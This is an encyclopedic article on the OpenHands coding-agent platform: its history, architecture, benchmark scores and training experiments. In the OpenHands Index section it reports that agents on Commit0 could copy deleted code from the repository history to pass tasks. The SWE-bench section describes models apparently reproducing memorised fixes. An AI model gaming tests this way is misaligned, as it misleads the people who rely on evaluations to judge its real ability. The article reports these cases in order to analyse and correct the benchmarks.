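# OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin): the open-source software engineering agent platform

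## Where OpenHands came from and how its agents work

OpenHands is an open-source platform for AI agents that develop software. A user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and consults web pages until it finishes or gets stuck. The user chooses the agent's language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, such as Anthropic's Claude), and OpenHands supplies the rest of the system. Volunteers started the project in 2024, and a company of the same name now leads it.

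### From a README to a company

In March 2024 the startup Cognition released a demonstration video of Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer. Cognition kept Devin's code closed. Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, of the Qwen language model team, responded by starting a public GitHub repository called OpenDevin. *One Year of OpenHands* (Neubig, 2025) gives the start date as 12 March 2024. GitHub dates the repository to 03:33 UTC on 13 March, which was still the evening of 12 March in the United States.

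At first the repository held only a README, the text file that introduces a project. Robert Brennan, who had worked on products at open-source companies, found it by searching for "is Devin open source?" and remembers one paragraph that read, "We're gonna build Devin, but open source." Hevesi (2024), in *OpenHands*, collected this and the other founders' recollections for the company's blog. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed how many people had already starred the empty project, offered to put an interface online that night, and used Claude to make one that looked like Devin's. Xingyao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, had planned to reach something like Devin in the fifth year of the PhD, lost a night's sleep over Cognition's video about Devin, and joined the next day. Brennan thinks that it helped to start with an interface people could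 see, even with nothing working behind it, and that Cognition's video gave every volunteer the same idea of what to build.

Investors got in touch within a week or two of the project taking off. Brennan asked each of the six most committed early contributors about starting a company. Three preferred to keep their jobs at Alibaba and a research lab in China, and Brennan, Neubig and Wang went ahead. *Introducing All Hands AI* (Neubig, 2024) announced the company on 15 July 2024 and still called the project OpenDevin. The project had been renamed OpenHands by 5 September, when *All Hands Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development* (Brennan, 2024) reported a $5 million seed round led by Menlo Ventures. The company had also taken the name OpenHands by the time it announced an $18.8 million Series A round led by Madrona. Its *In the news* page dates that round to 18 November 2025,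 though it dates the seed round three days later than the release does. Brennan is chief executive, Wang chief AI officer and Neubig chief scientist, according to the notes to Brennan's talk *Sandboxes Aren't Optional*.

The company likes to cite its GitHub stars, which passed 50,000 in the first year and stood at about 85,000 on the OpenHands page in 2026. A star is a one-click bookmark, and people were starring the project before there was any code to run, so the count measures attention rather than use. Amplifying's *OpenHands* page, part of an index of coding agents, lists 89,167 stars and roughly 58,500 pieces of public GitHub work carrying the agent's signature, as of June 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Code, Amplifying's *Compare Coding Agents* estimates 12.5 million public commits (saved changes to code). The index is a preview, its units differ from agent to agent, and it misses private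 repositories, where a company's engineers would do most of their work. Still, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about two hundredfold.

### Actions, observations and the event stream

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks again. This software is called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), and it holds the instructions, tools and memory. OpenHands is, at its core, a scaffold. An action is something the agent asks to have done, such as a command or an edit, and the result is an observation. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the original design, also counts a message from the user as an observation. Actions and observations all go into the event stream,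 a chronological record of the session.

In an invented example, a shop's program should take 10% off a price, and a user reports that the test `test_discount` fails. The report becomes event 1. The scaffold calls the model with a system message (standing instructions about its role and tools) followed by event 1. This input contains none of the shop's code, so the model returns a bash command (a command for the Linux terminal) that prints the file `pricing.py`. The scaffold records the command as event 2, runs it, and records the printed file as event 3.

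For the second call, the scaffold sends the system message again with events 1 to 3. The model's input now includes the file, where one line returns `price * 0.1` but a ten per cent discount needs `price * 0.9`. The model replies with an edit to that line (event 4), and the next observation shows the changed lines (event 5).

Events 1 to 5 make up the third input. The model's next action is to rerun the test (event 6), and the test program's output, which shows that `test_discount` passes, becomes event 7. The fourth input contains events 1 to 7, and the model responds with a finish action (event 8), which stops the loop. If the test had failed again, event 7 would have contained the error message, and the model would probably have made another edit. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a fix, an agent can find out that its fix was wrong.

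The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the history every time. In the example, the four inputs contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 events, 16 in all. A session of *n* calls, each with one action and one observation, sends *n*² events to the model, so 100 calls send 10,000. Long sessions therefore get expensive, and the history eventually exceeds the context window, the maximum text that a model can take in at once.

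### The 2024 design: one function and a few general actions

In the original platform, a developer defines an agent mainly by writing one function, `step`, which takes the current state and returns the next action. The state consists of the event stream plus some bookkeeping, such as the money spent so far on model calls. The minimal agent that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 is about thirty lines long. Its `step` function turns each past action and observation into a message, calls the model, and classifies the reply as a finish signal, a bash command, Python code, a browser instruction, or plain text for the user. A separate part of the platform, the runtime, then runs the action inside a Docker sandbox that contains a bash shell, a Python session, and a Chromium browser.

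That short list of actions comes from CodeAct, a design from Wang's earlier research. Many agents at the time had a fixed set of tools. The developer wrote a tool for each job, and the model named a tool and filled in its arguments. A CodeAct agent instead writes code, which the scaffold runs. The argument for this design is that it is more general. Bash and Python can already search files, call web services, start programs and combine these steps in a single action, so three actions (bash, Python, browser) cover most of what a programmer does at a computer. If no suitable tool exists, the agent can write a Python function and use it immediately. The browser action uses a small language from the BrowserGym project, with instructions to navigate, click, type and scroll. Developers who prefer a fixed set of tools can still provide one by writing the tools as Python functions.

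Some jobs are awkward in raw code. For example, a model that uses a shell command to replace three lines in the middle of a long file can easily damage the lines around them. SWE-agent, another open agent from 2024, had drawn attention to the importance of tools made for such jobs. OpenHands collected its own in AgentSkills, a Python package that loads automatically into the agent's Python session. To keep the package small, the maintainers add a tool only if the model cannot readily write the code for it directly, or if the tool has to call another model, for instance to turn speech into text. A tool for reading tables with the popular `pandas` library would not qualify, because language models already know `pandas`. `edit_file`, which changes a file from a given line, does qualify, as does `parse_image`, which sends a picture to a model that can interpret images. `parse_pdf`, which extracts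 the text from a PDF, seems more doubtful, because a few lines of code using an existing library would do much the same.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, using an action called `AgentDelegateAction`. The default agent, CodeActAgent, had only limited browsing ability in 2024, so it could pass a job such as filling in a web form to BrowsingAgent, a specialist with its own prompt. Contributors could add such specialists to a shared collection, which held more than ten agents when the paper came out. The easiest kind to make was the "micro agent", which reuses a general agent's code and changes little beyond the prompt.

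### Why the developers rebuilt it

By 2025 the first version, V0, had become hard to change. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*. Much of the structure dated from the project's first weeks, when speed mattered most, and one codebase held the agent, the web interface, the command-line tool, the hosting code and the benchmarks. Academics contributed many benchmarks, each of which needed additional software packages. These packages conflicted with one another, and the conflicts spread into the application that ordinary users installed.

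Configuration was worse, with more than 140 settings spread across 15 classes and 2,800 lines of code in V0. The command line, web interface, GitHub integration and hosted service each had their own rules about which settings overrode others, and each changed values in place, so two runs with identical parameters could behave differently. This was inconvenient for users and a more serious problem for researchers trying to compare two models under the same conditions. V0 also required every action to go through the sandbox, which V1 makes optional.

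V1 rests on the Software Agent SDK, a code library that the applications use and that knows nothing about them. It comes in four Python packages:

- `openhands.sdk` defines the basic parts: agent, conversation, model, tool and event.
- `openhands.tools` contains the actual tools.
- `openhands.workspace` provides the places where an agent can run, such as a Docker container or a remote machine.
- `openhands.agent_server` lets other programs start and follow agents over a network.

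A developer who only wants the core can install the core. The benchmarks live in a repository of their own.

V1 solved the configuration trouble by making almost everything unchangeable. Agents, tools and model connections cannot be altered once a program has created them. Everything that changes during a session is kept in one object, the conversation state. It contains the event log, which is V1's name for the event stream, and a few fields that record things such as whether the agent is running or paused. The log is append-only, so the software never edits or deletes earlier events. The software sends some events to the model, including messages, actions, observations and error reports, and keeps others, such as a user's request to pause, for its own use.

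Because the log is complete, the software can rebuild a session from it. It saves every event as a small file. After a crash, it loads the saved fields, reads the events back in order, looks for an action with no matching observation, and resumes from there. Replay recovers the session's state but does not make the model repeat its answers. Wang and colleagues timed saving and replay using records of 433 benchmark sessions, which contained 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, while a typical model call takes 1 to 30 seconds. Replaying the longest session, at 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds, or 32.1 including the search for an unfinished action. (Their summary says crash recovery takes under 20 milliseconds, which is true only of replay without the search.) The team decided against an ordinary database because it would have tied the library to one storage system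 and made offline replay difficult.

V1 also uses the log to handle histories that outgrow the context window. A component called the condenser has a model summarise a stretch of older events. The summary goes into the log as a new event, with a note of which events it replaces, and from the next call on, the model's input contains the summary instead of those events. In the discount example, the printed file and the edit might shrink to a sentence saying that the agent had corrected the discount formula in `pricing.py`. The full events stay on disk, where a person can inspect them, but the model cannot use a detail that the summary omits. Wang and colleagues cite the company's own tests, in which the default condenser cut model costs by up to half with no loss of performance.

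Actions are stricter in V1. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the software checks the arguments against the tool's definition before running anything. Bash is still available as one of several tools. Developers can also add outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and the agent uses them in the same way as the built-in ones. Delegation is now a tool too. The main agent starts sub-agents, which share its model settings and files but have their own conversations, and waits until all of them have finished.

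V1 lets users choose models from more than 100 providers through a library called LiteLLM. It also supports models that were never trained to make structured tool requests, by writing the tool descriptions into the prompt and extracting the requests from the plain text of the reply. Developers can switch models within a session. In one example from the SDK paper, a short routing function sends messages that contain images to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and everything else to the cheaper Devstral Small.

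### The products in late 2026

Most users in late 2026 encounter OpenHands through Agent Canvas, a browser workspace that runs several agent conversations side by side. It can also start conversations on a schedule or in response to outside events, such as a new pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. In *Introducing Agent Canvas*, Greene explains that automatic starts were added because developers were moving from long conversations with one agent towards automating recurring jobs, like dependency updates and code review. Development is fast. In *OpenHands in August*, Vinson counted eight releases in August 2026, with 168 merged contributions from 47 people outside the company.

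Besides OpenHands' own agent, Canvas can run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all of which are offered on the setup screen and connect through a shared standard, the Agent Client Protocol. A user who picks Claude Code gets Anthropic's scaffold, including its prompts and loop, while OpenHands provides the interface and scheduling. So, unlike in 2024, knowing that someone used OpenHands isn't enough to tell which agent did the work.

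Brethof AI's *OpenHands Agent Canvas review*, an outside test on Linux, is favourable with reservations. It praises the choice of agents and the free installation, which requires no account. But the reviewers found that by default the agent commits changes without asking, and that the page contacts the company's analytics service before the user has answered the question about usage data, and again after the user refuses. They describe Canvas as a beta product in the middle of a rebuild.

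The company sells large organisations the Agent Control Plane, which it launched on 6 May 2026 as the centre of OpenHands Enterprise. Brennan's *The Software Agent Control Plane* divides the field into three layers: the harness, the environment in which agents run, and a control plane from which a company supervises many agents. Administrators use the control plane to decide which models, passwords and outside tools an agent may use, and to set budgets. OpenHands' *From Agents to Systems* (2026) describes how the system logs each conversation under a user's name and tracks its cost. Brennan argues that firms which spent freely on agents in 2025 began asking in 2026 what they had gained from the spending. Some, including Stripe and Coinbase, had already built their own control planes.

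OpenHands used to describe its command-line tool in the documentation as "feature-complete and primarily maintained for stability". It now describes the tool as "no longer actively maintained" and directs people who want a local installation to Canvas. The old local web interface is also being phased out, and V0's backend is kept in an archived repository for reference.

Canvas is free under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, though users normally pay a provider for the model or run one on their own hardware. OpenHands Cloud, the hosted version, is also free for a single user, with a cap on conversations. OpenHands' *Pricing that fits your rollout* lists a Teams plan at $499 a month for up to ten users and 5,000 sessions, which adds individual accounts, single sign-on and budget controls, and an Enterprise plan at a negotiated price. The MIT licence does not cover everything the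 company publishes. An earlier OpenHands README excluded the enterprise directory, whose code was public but required a paid licence to run for more than a month. According to the current documentation, users should check each repository's licence separately.

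## Benchmark tests: SWE-bench and other results

Most of the published evidence on how well OpenHands works comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems released in 2023. OpenHands' scores have risen substantially since the project began, but much of the increase comes from better language models, and by 2026 the benchmark itself had serious problems.

### How a SWE-bench task works

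Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch (a set of changes to that code).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how tests then decide the result. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is properly fixed. Regression tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which catches patches that fix one feature but break another. The agent sees neither kind, and its patch must pass all of them. In the discount example from the previous section, the agent could rerun `test_discount` to check its work. Under SWE-bench rules, it would have only the complaint that prices are wrong and would have to write its own test.

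The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks. In 2024 Wang and colleagues put the price of a full run at $6,900, so most developers use a subset. The 300-task Lite subset is mainly meant to make testing cheaper, while the 500-task Verified subset is meant to make it fairer. To create Verified, OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers in 2024, and removed tasks with vague descriptions or tests that could reject a correct fix. Scores on the two subsets are not interchangeable, because the same OpenHands agent scored about 11 points higher on Verified than on Lite in November 2024.

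### The first evaluation, in 2024

Wang and colleagues' first OpenHands paper covers 15 benchmarks: seven for software, two for web browsing, and six for other tasks such as answering graduate-level science questions. On SWE-bench Lite, CodeActAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 78 of the 300 tasks (26.0%) at an average cost of $1.10 per task. Agentless, a rival that takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose its actions, resolved 82 (27.3%).

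OpenHands compares less well with Agentless when both use GPT-4o, resolving only 22.0% of tasks (66). WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. OpenHands completed 15.3% of them by passing the browsing to its specialist BrowsingAgent, while the best system in the comparison completed 20.2%.

The paper's main claim was that one agent with one system prompt was competitive in software, browsing and general assistance, while most of its rivals were built for a single field. The results partly support this. The most convincing comes from ML-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, where OpenHands scored 76.5% and the coding tool Aider 64.4%, both with GPT-4o. Its 52.0% on GPQA, a set of science questions, is less informative because the 38.8% it beat came from GPT-4, an older model, working without an agent's tools. OpenHands did worse than other systems on some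 benchmarks. It solved 50.0% of the coding problems in MINT, where a simpler agent with an older model solved 59.6%. On MiniWoB++, a set of small browsing exercises, it scored about 40%, while a specially trained system scored 91.1%.

### Rising scores on Verified, and the critic model

In *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (2024), Neubig and Wang announced scores of 53% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on SWE-bench Lite, and said that both ranked first. The release notes in NewReleases' *All-Hands-AI/OpenHands 0.12.0* link these scores to version 0.12.0. The Lite score was nearly 16 percentage points higher than in the first paper. Neubig and Wang list three changes: the agent now made structured tool requests, it used a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several fixes made it easier to move between directories. Because these changes were introduced together, the scores can't show how much each one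 contributed.

By April 2025 the agent resolved 60.6% of Verified in a single attempt, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To go further, the company left the agent alone and let it try each task up to five times. It then trained a second model, the critic, to choose among the attempts. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes the procedure:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, with the model's temperature (its degree of randomness) set high enough that the attempts differ.
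2. The software throws out patches that fail regression tests or tests meant to reproduce the reported bug.
3. The critic scores the trajectory behind each remaining patch, and the patch with the highest score becomes the answer.

With five attempts, the number of resolved tasks rose from 303 to 332, a resolve rate of 66.4%. The filter and the critic both contributed to this gain.

To learn what a good attempt looks like, the critic needed examples of success and failure from outside SWE-bench, since otherwise it might simply have learned the answers. The company had its agent work on SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks with tests that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built for training. If the finished patch passed all its tests, the last action in the trajectory got a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Each earlier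 action got 0.99 times the reward of the action after it:

*r*ₜ = 0.99 × *r*ₜ₊₁

In a successful attempt with 50 actions, the last action gets 1, the one before it 0.99, and the first about 0.61. Every action in a failed attempt gets 0. The company then trained an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to predict these numbers.

All Hands AI says that this helps the critic understand which actions contributed to the outcome, but that seems too strong. Within one successful attempt, the reward depends only on how close an action is to the end, so an unnecessary action gets nearly the same reward as the edit that fixed the bug. The critic can learn the difference only indirectly, because some kinds of action appear more often in successful attempts.

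Five attempts also cost roughly five times as much as one, not counting the cost of the critic, for a gain of 5.8 points. The company describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the number of attempts adds about the same amount, here roughly 2.5 points.

A later critic can reduce the number of attempts needed. OpenHands (2026) trained it partly on "code survival", a measure of whether an agent's code stayed in use, and tested it on the SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Choosing among eight attempts at random gave a correct patch 57.9% of the time, and choosing with the critic gave one 73.8% of the time. When the critic could also stop further attempts early, the agent needed only 1.35 attempts on average and still beat random choice by 17.7 percentage points. The gain over the whole benchmark would be smaller, because the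 critic's choice makes no difference on tasks where all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

All these scores depend on both the scaffold and the model. Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, and the rebuild of OpenHands let its developers do this. In the SDK paper, Wang and colleagues ran the old platform, V0, and the new one, V1, on SWE-bench Verified with the same two models.

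| Model | V0 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 72.8% |

With Sonnet 4, the scaffold made no visible difference. With Sonnet 4.5, V1 scored 8.2 points higher than V0, which Wang and colleagues credit to extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. V1 supports this mode, and adding it to V0 would have taken a lot of work. In V0, Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4, and the outdated scaffold may well have been the reason.

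How much of this could be chance? If the 500 tasks are treated as a sample of all the similar issues an agent might meet, the standard error of a resolve rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500). At *p* = 0.7 this comes to 2.05 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way. For the difference between two separate scores the margin is wider, at about 5.7 points. The 8.2-point gain is outside it. The tie at 68.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also fit a real difference of several points in either direction. (Both scaffolds faced the same tasks, so the true margins are probably narrower, but working them out would take the result for each task.)

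The gain is better supported than the explanation for it. V1 differs from V0 in many ways, and Wang and colleagues don't report the obvious check, a run of V1 with extended thinking switched off.

Other evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the choice of scaffold changes the scores of recent top models by 11 to 15 points. Anthropic raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Verified from 62.3% to 70.3% with a custom scaffold. But a good scaffold can be small. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on Verified for mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of Python.

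### Five kinds of task and the OpenHands Index

Fixing issues is only part of a programmer's work. For the SDK paper, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models with V1 on five kinds of task, and compared the best result for each kind of task with the best published result they could find.

| Task | Benchmark | Best with OpenHands | Model | Best published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues | SWE-bench Verified | 76.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% |
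| Building software from scratch | Commit0 | 56.2% | GPT-5.4 | 12.5% |
| Frontend (what users see and click) | SWE-bench Multimodal | 44.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| Writing tests that expose bugs | SWT-Bench | 78.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0% |
| Finding information | GAIA | 80.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% |

They count this as the state of the art on three of the five tasks. For one of the three, frontend work, nobody had previously published a score on the same test set.

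The paper also reports two different scores for GPT-5.4 on Commit0. The text gives 62.5%, 12.5 points ahead of second place, but the table gives 56.2%, level with Claude Opus 4.6. Every published OpenHands score on Commit0 is a multiple of one sixteenth, which implies that the test has only 16 tasks and that the two scores differ by one task. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about 24 points.

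In *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, Neubig (2026) explains why the company had to replace its old Commit0 scores, which included 62.5% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 50.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. In a Commit0 task, an agent is given an existing code library with most of the code removed and has to write it again. The original setup left the library's full history in place, so an agent could look up the deleted code and copy it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University noticed the problem by using Hodoscope, a tool that groups similar agent actions so that unusual ones stand out. After the company removed the history and reran the tests, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and took almost four times as long. The four other models that Neubig lists each lost about 12.5 points, or two tasks.

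The same five benchmarks make up the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that the company launched in January 2026 with nine models (OpenHands, 2026). The company chose the five areas based on how people used its hosted service, and it reports cost and running time as well as accuracy. The 2 June 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face includes newer models than the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest average score (71.9), followed by Opus 4.7 (68.2), Opus 4.6 (66.7) and GPT-5.5 (65.9). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scores 58.2. Labs have released stronger models since that snapshot.

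Small gaps between scores on the Index mean little. Commit0 counts for a fifth of the average, so solving one more of its 16 tasks raises a model's score by 1.25 points, nearly the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The models also ran on different versions of the SDK. The Index is more useful for showing where each model is strong. *The OpenHands Index*, Michelini and Neubig's review of its first three months, found Claude well ahead at software testing and GPT ahead at finding information, while DeepSeek's model did solid work at a tenth of Claude's price.

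### An independent comparison

OpenHands' developers produced nearly all the figures so far. An independent study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), tested seven open agent frameworks with the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1), the same 100-step limit, and each framework's default tools.

On SWE-bench Lite, OpenHands came fourth, resolving 146 of the 300 tasks (49%), behind SE-Agent with 161, SWE-agent with 159 and Trae with 154. The gaps are within the margin of error, which is nearly 6 points on a test of this size. Yin and colleagues also adapted the prompts for this test from SWE-agent's own, which may have biased the results. The other three frameworks resolved 10% or less, largely because they had no tools for producing a valid patch.

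OpenHands did best at writing new programs from 1,200 short descriptions. Yin and colleagues multiplied three scores between 0 and 1: how complete the program was, whether it ran, and how well it matched the description. OpenHands's programs were less complete than average, but they all ran, and its overall score was 0.60 × 1.00 × 0.79 = 0.47, just ahead of SE-Agent's best round at 0.46 and GPTswarm at 0.45. In a third test, OpenHands found 59% of the known security flaws in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and came fifth.

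The full evaluation cost $115 with OpenHands, the third-highest total of the seven frameworks. On Lite, OpenHands cost about 18 cents a task, while Trae cost 5 cents and fixed slightly more. OpenHands also sent the model more text than any other framework, about 664 million tokens (word fragments) on Lite, because its agent took many steps and the scaffold resends the history at each one. DeepSeek charges $0.07 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and $0.56 for new text. Without that discount, the input for Lite would have cost about $370, but the actual bill for Lite was $54. OpenHands would cost much more to run with a provider that offers no such discount.

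Yin and colleagues found that OpenHands was one of several good scaffolds when all used the same model. Their results don't support All Hands AI's claim, in its April 2025 post about the critic, that OpenHands was "the best agent out there for a wide variety of tasks". Its first places on leaderboards had also depended on strong models and, for the critic result, on repeated attempts.

### The limits of SWE-bench

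SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. OpenAI checked for this by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the changed line of code when given only a task's ID number.

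The tests in SWE-bench Verified are also less reliable than the name suggests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues, but the agent is given only one.

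An agent that solved every task in Verified except these 82 would score 83.6%, but OpenHands' benchmark guide puts the newest models in the low to mid 90s as of July 2026. The models may have solved some of the extra tasks by lucky guesses, but memory is a more likely explanation for many of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, its written reasoning included a parameter name that the issue did not require, and the software version that introduced the parameter.

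OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation about five months later, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit and estimated that 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Some of Pro's tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports results on 484 of the Verified tasks, and the OpenHands Index still uses Verified for issue fixing. But Verified now does little to distinguish the best models. On SWE-rebench, which collects new issues every month, the top scores were in the mid-60s in July 2026, although its tasks get less human checking and some may be unfair.

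Leaked answers distort comparisons between scaffolds less than they distort comparisons between models. V0 and V1 both ran Sonnet 4.5, so leaks are unlikely to explain the 8.2-point gap between them. Leaks could still hide a gap if the model had memorized enough answers to succeed in either scaffold.

SWE-bench would still be narrow even with better tests. All its tasks come from 12 Python projects, and 114 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite come from one of them, the web framework Django. Each task comes with a written issue and a working environment, whereas an agent in a company may have to deal with private packages, passwords and changes that span several repositories. A colleague also has to review the agent's work, and SWE-bench doesn't measure the time this takes.

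## Training experiments: OpenHands LM and open agent research

OpenHands published its scaffold from the start, but most of its best scores came from Claude, a closed model that ran on Anthropic's servers. Users could read and change the code around the model, but they paid for every call, sent their own code to another company, and could not retrain the model. Wang complained in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B* that even someone with an open-source agent was "still reliant on API calls to an external service".

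The company responded with OpenHands LM, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model's page at the hosting company Featherless, *OpenHands/openhands-lm-32b-v0.1* (2025), lists a publication date of 26 March 2025 and an MIT licence.

### Training on successful trajectories

The company started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that wrote code well but performed poorly as an agent. When Pan and colleagues ran it in OpenHands, it resolved only 7.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 29.4% of the tasks, it got stuck, repeating the same action three times in a row.

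To turn it into a better agent, the company used a simple recipe:

1. An existing agent attempts tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection of training tasks that also supplied data for the critic model.
2. The software runs each task's tests on the finished patch.
3. If the patch passes, the trajectory goes into the training set. If not, the software discards it.
4. The company fine-tunes the Qwen model (trains it further) on the trajectories that remain.

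In step 4, the model learns to predict the successful agent's next action. If *h*ₜ is everything in the session before action *a*ₜ, training adjusts the parameters to increase the sum of log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) over all actions in the training set. In the discount example, the model would become more likely to change `0.1` to `0.9` after seeing the bug report and the file.

Wang calls the framework "RL-based", and OpenRouter's *all-hands* page describes the model as trained with reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues use a more accurate name, rejection sampling fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning proper, the model being trained makes the attempts itself, learns from the results, and tries again. Here a different agent made all the attempts, and the tests, though similar to a reward, only determined which ones the model was trained to imitate.

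Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, another open 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning. It started as Qwen3-32B and attempted about 4,500 tasks. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of tests within five minutes, and otherwise 0. Training weighted each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. If one of four attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. Training therefore makes the actions in the failed attempts less likely, whereas OpenHands LM's training didn't use failed attempts at all. After 200 training steps, DeepSWE-Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%.

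Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and a weak model produces few successes to learn from. Training a model to copy a stronger agent avoids these problems, but the model rarely gets much better than the agent it copies.

### SWE-Gym and its results

The recipe needs tasks on which software can check a patch. SWE-bench's own training set has 19,008 tasks but doesn't include working environments for running the tests, so Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym. They extracted 64,689 issues from 358 Python repositories, then concentrated on 11 repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Installing the right packages for each version of the code took about 200 hours of human work. They kept 2,438 tasks on which the human fix passed more tests than the old code. The tasks are probably harder than SWE-bench's, since the average fix changes about 70 lines instead of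 33. Nearly a third of the tasks come from `pandas`.

Pan and colleagues then ran OpenHands on these tasks with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 491 successful trajectories covering only 294 different tasks. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them raised its score on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, and on Lite from 3.0% to 15.3%. The model still got stuck in 23.8% of the Verified tasks. Its score was still rising when all the trajectories had been used, so Pan and colleagues expected more of them to help. OpenHands LM's higher score fits that prediction, but Wang does not say how many trajectories it was trained on or which model produced them.

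They also tried to improve the model without a stronger teacher. The fine-tuned model made six attempts at each SWE-Gym task and succeeded 868 times. Pan and colleagues added these trajectories to the original 491 and trained the base model again, but the Lite score fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggest that a better training algorithm or a stronger base model might have helped. In tests with another scaffold, they found that a model's own successes come disproportionately from easy tasks, which may also have contributed to the drop.

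The open model in this experiment got its new skills from two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude. This training method depended on them, though users could run the resulting model without them. Later projects used open-weight teacher models instead.

One of these projects, *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), also casts doubt on step 3 of the recipe. A teacher model changed a codebase, described the change, and then tried to reproduce it from the description alone. Shen and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of lines from the original patch that reappeared in the new one. With up to 7,400 training examples, models trained only on perfect matches did no better than models trained on unchecked trajectories. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt can demonstrate useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. However, a patch can differ from the original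 and still be good, so their experiment doesn't show that failed SWE-Gym attempts would have worked equally well.

### What OpenHands LM could and could not do

OpenHands LM resolved 37.2% of SWE-bench Verified (186 tasks). DeepSeek V3 0324, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, resolved 38.8% (194 tasks). The difference is well within the margin of error. Matching a model 20 times larger, at least on this benchmark, was an achievement for a small company.

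The company's "iterative" protocol allowed up to three attempts at a task, so the 37.2% was not strictly a single-attempt score. Wang doesn't give the score after the first attempt. The same protocol raised the score of a later model, Devstral, from 43.0% to 46.8% (Rozière, Neubig, Guinet and colleagues, 2025, *Devstral*). A few points of OpenHands LM's improvement over its base model may therefore come from the protocol.

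Wang said the model might do worse on work other than GitHub issues, sometimes repeated steps, and was "somewhat sensitive to quantization" (storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory).

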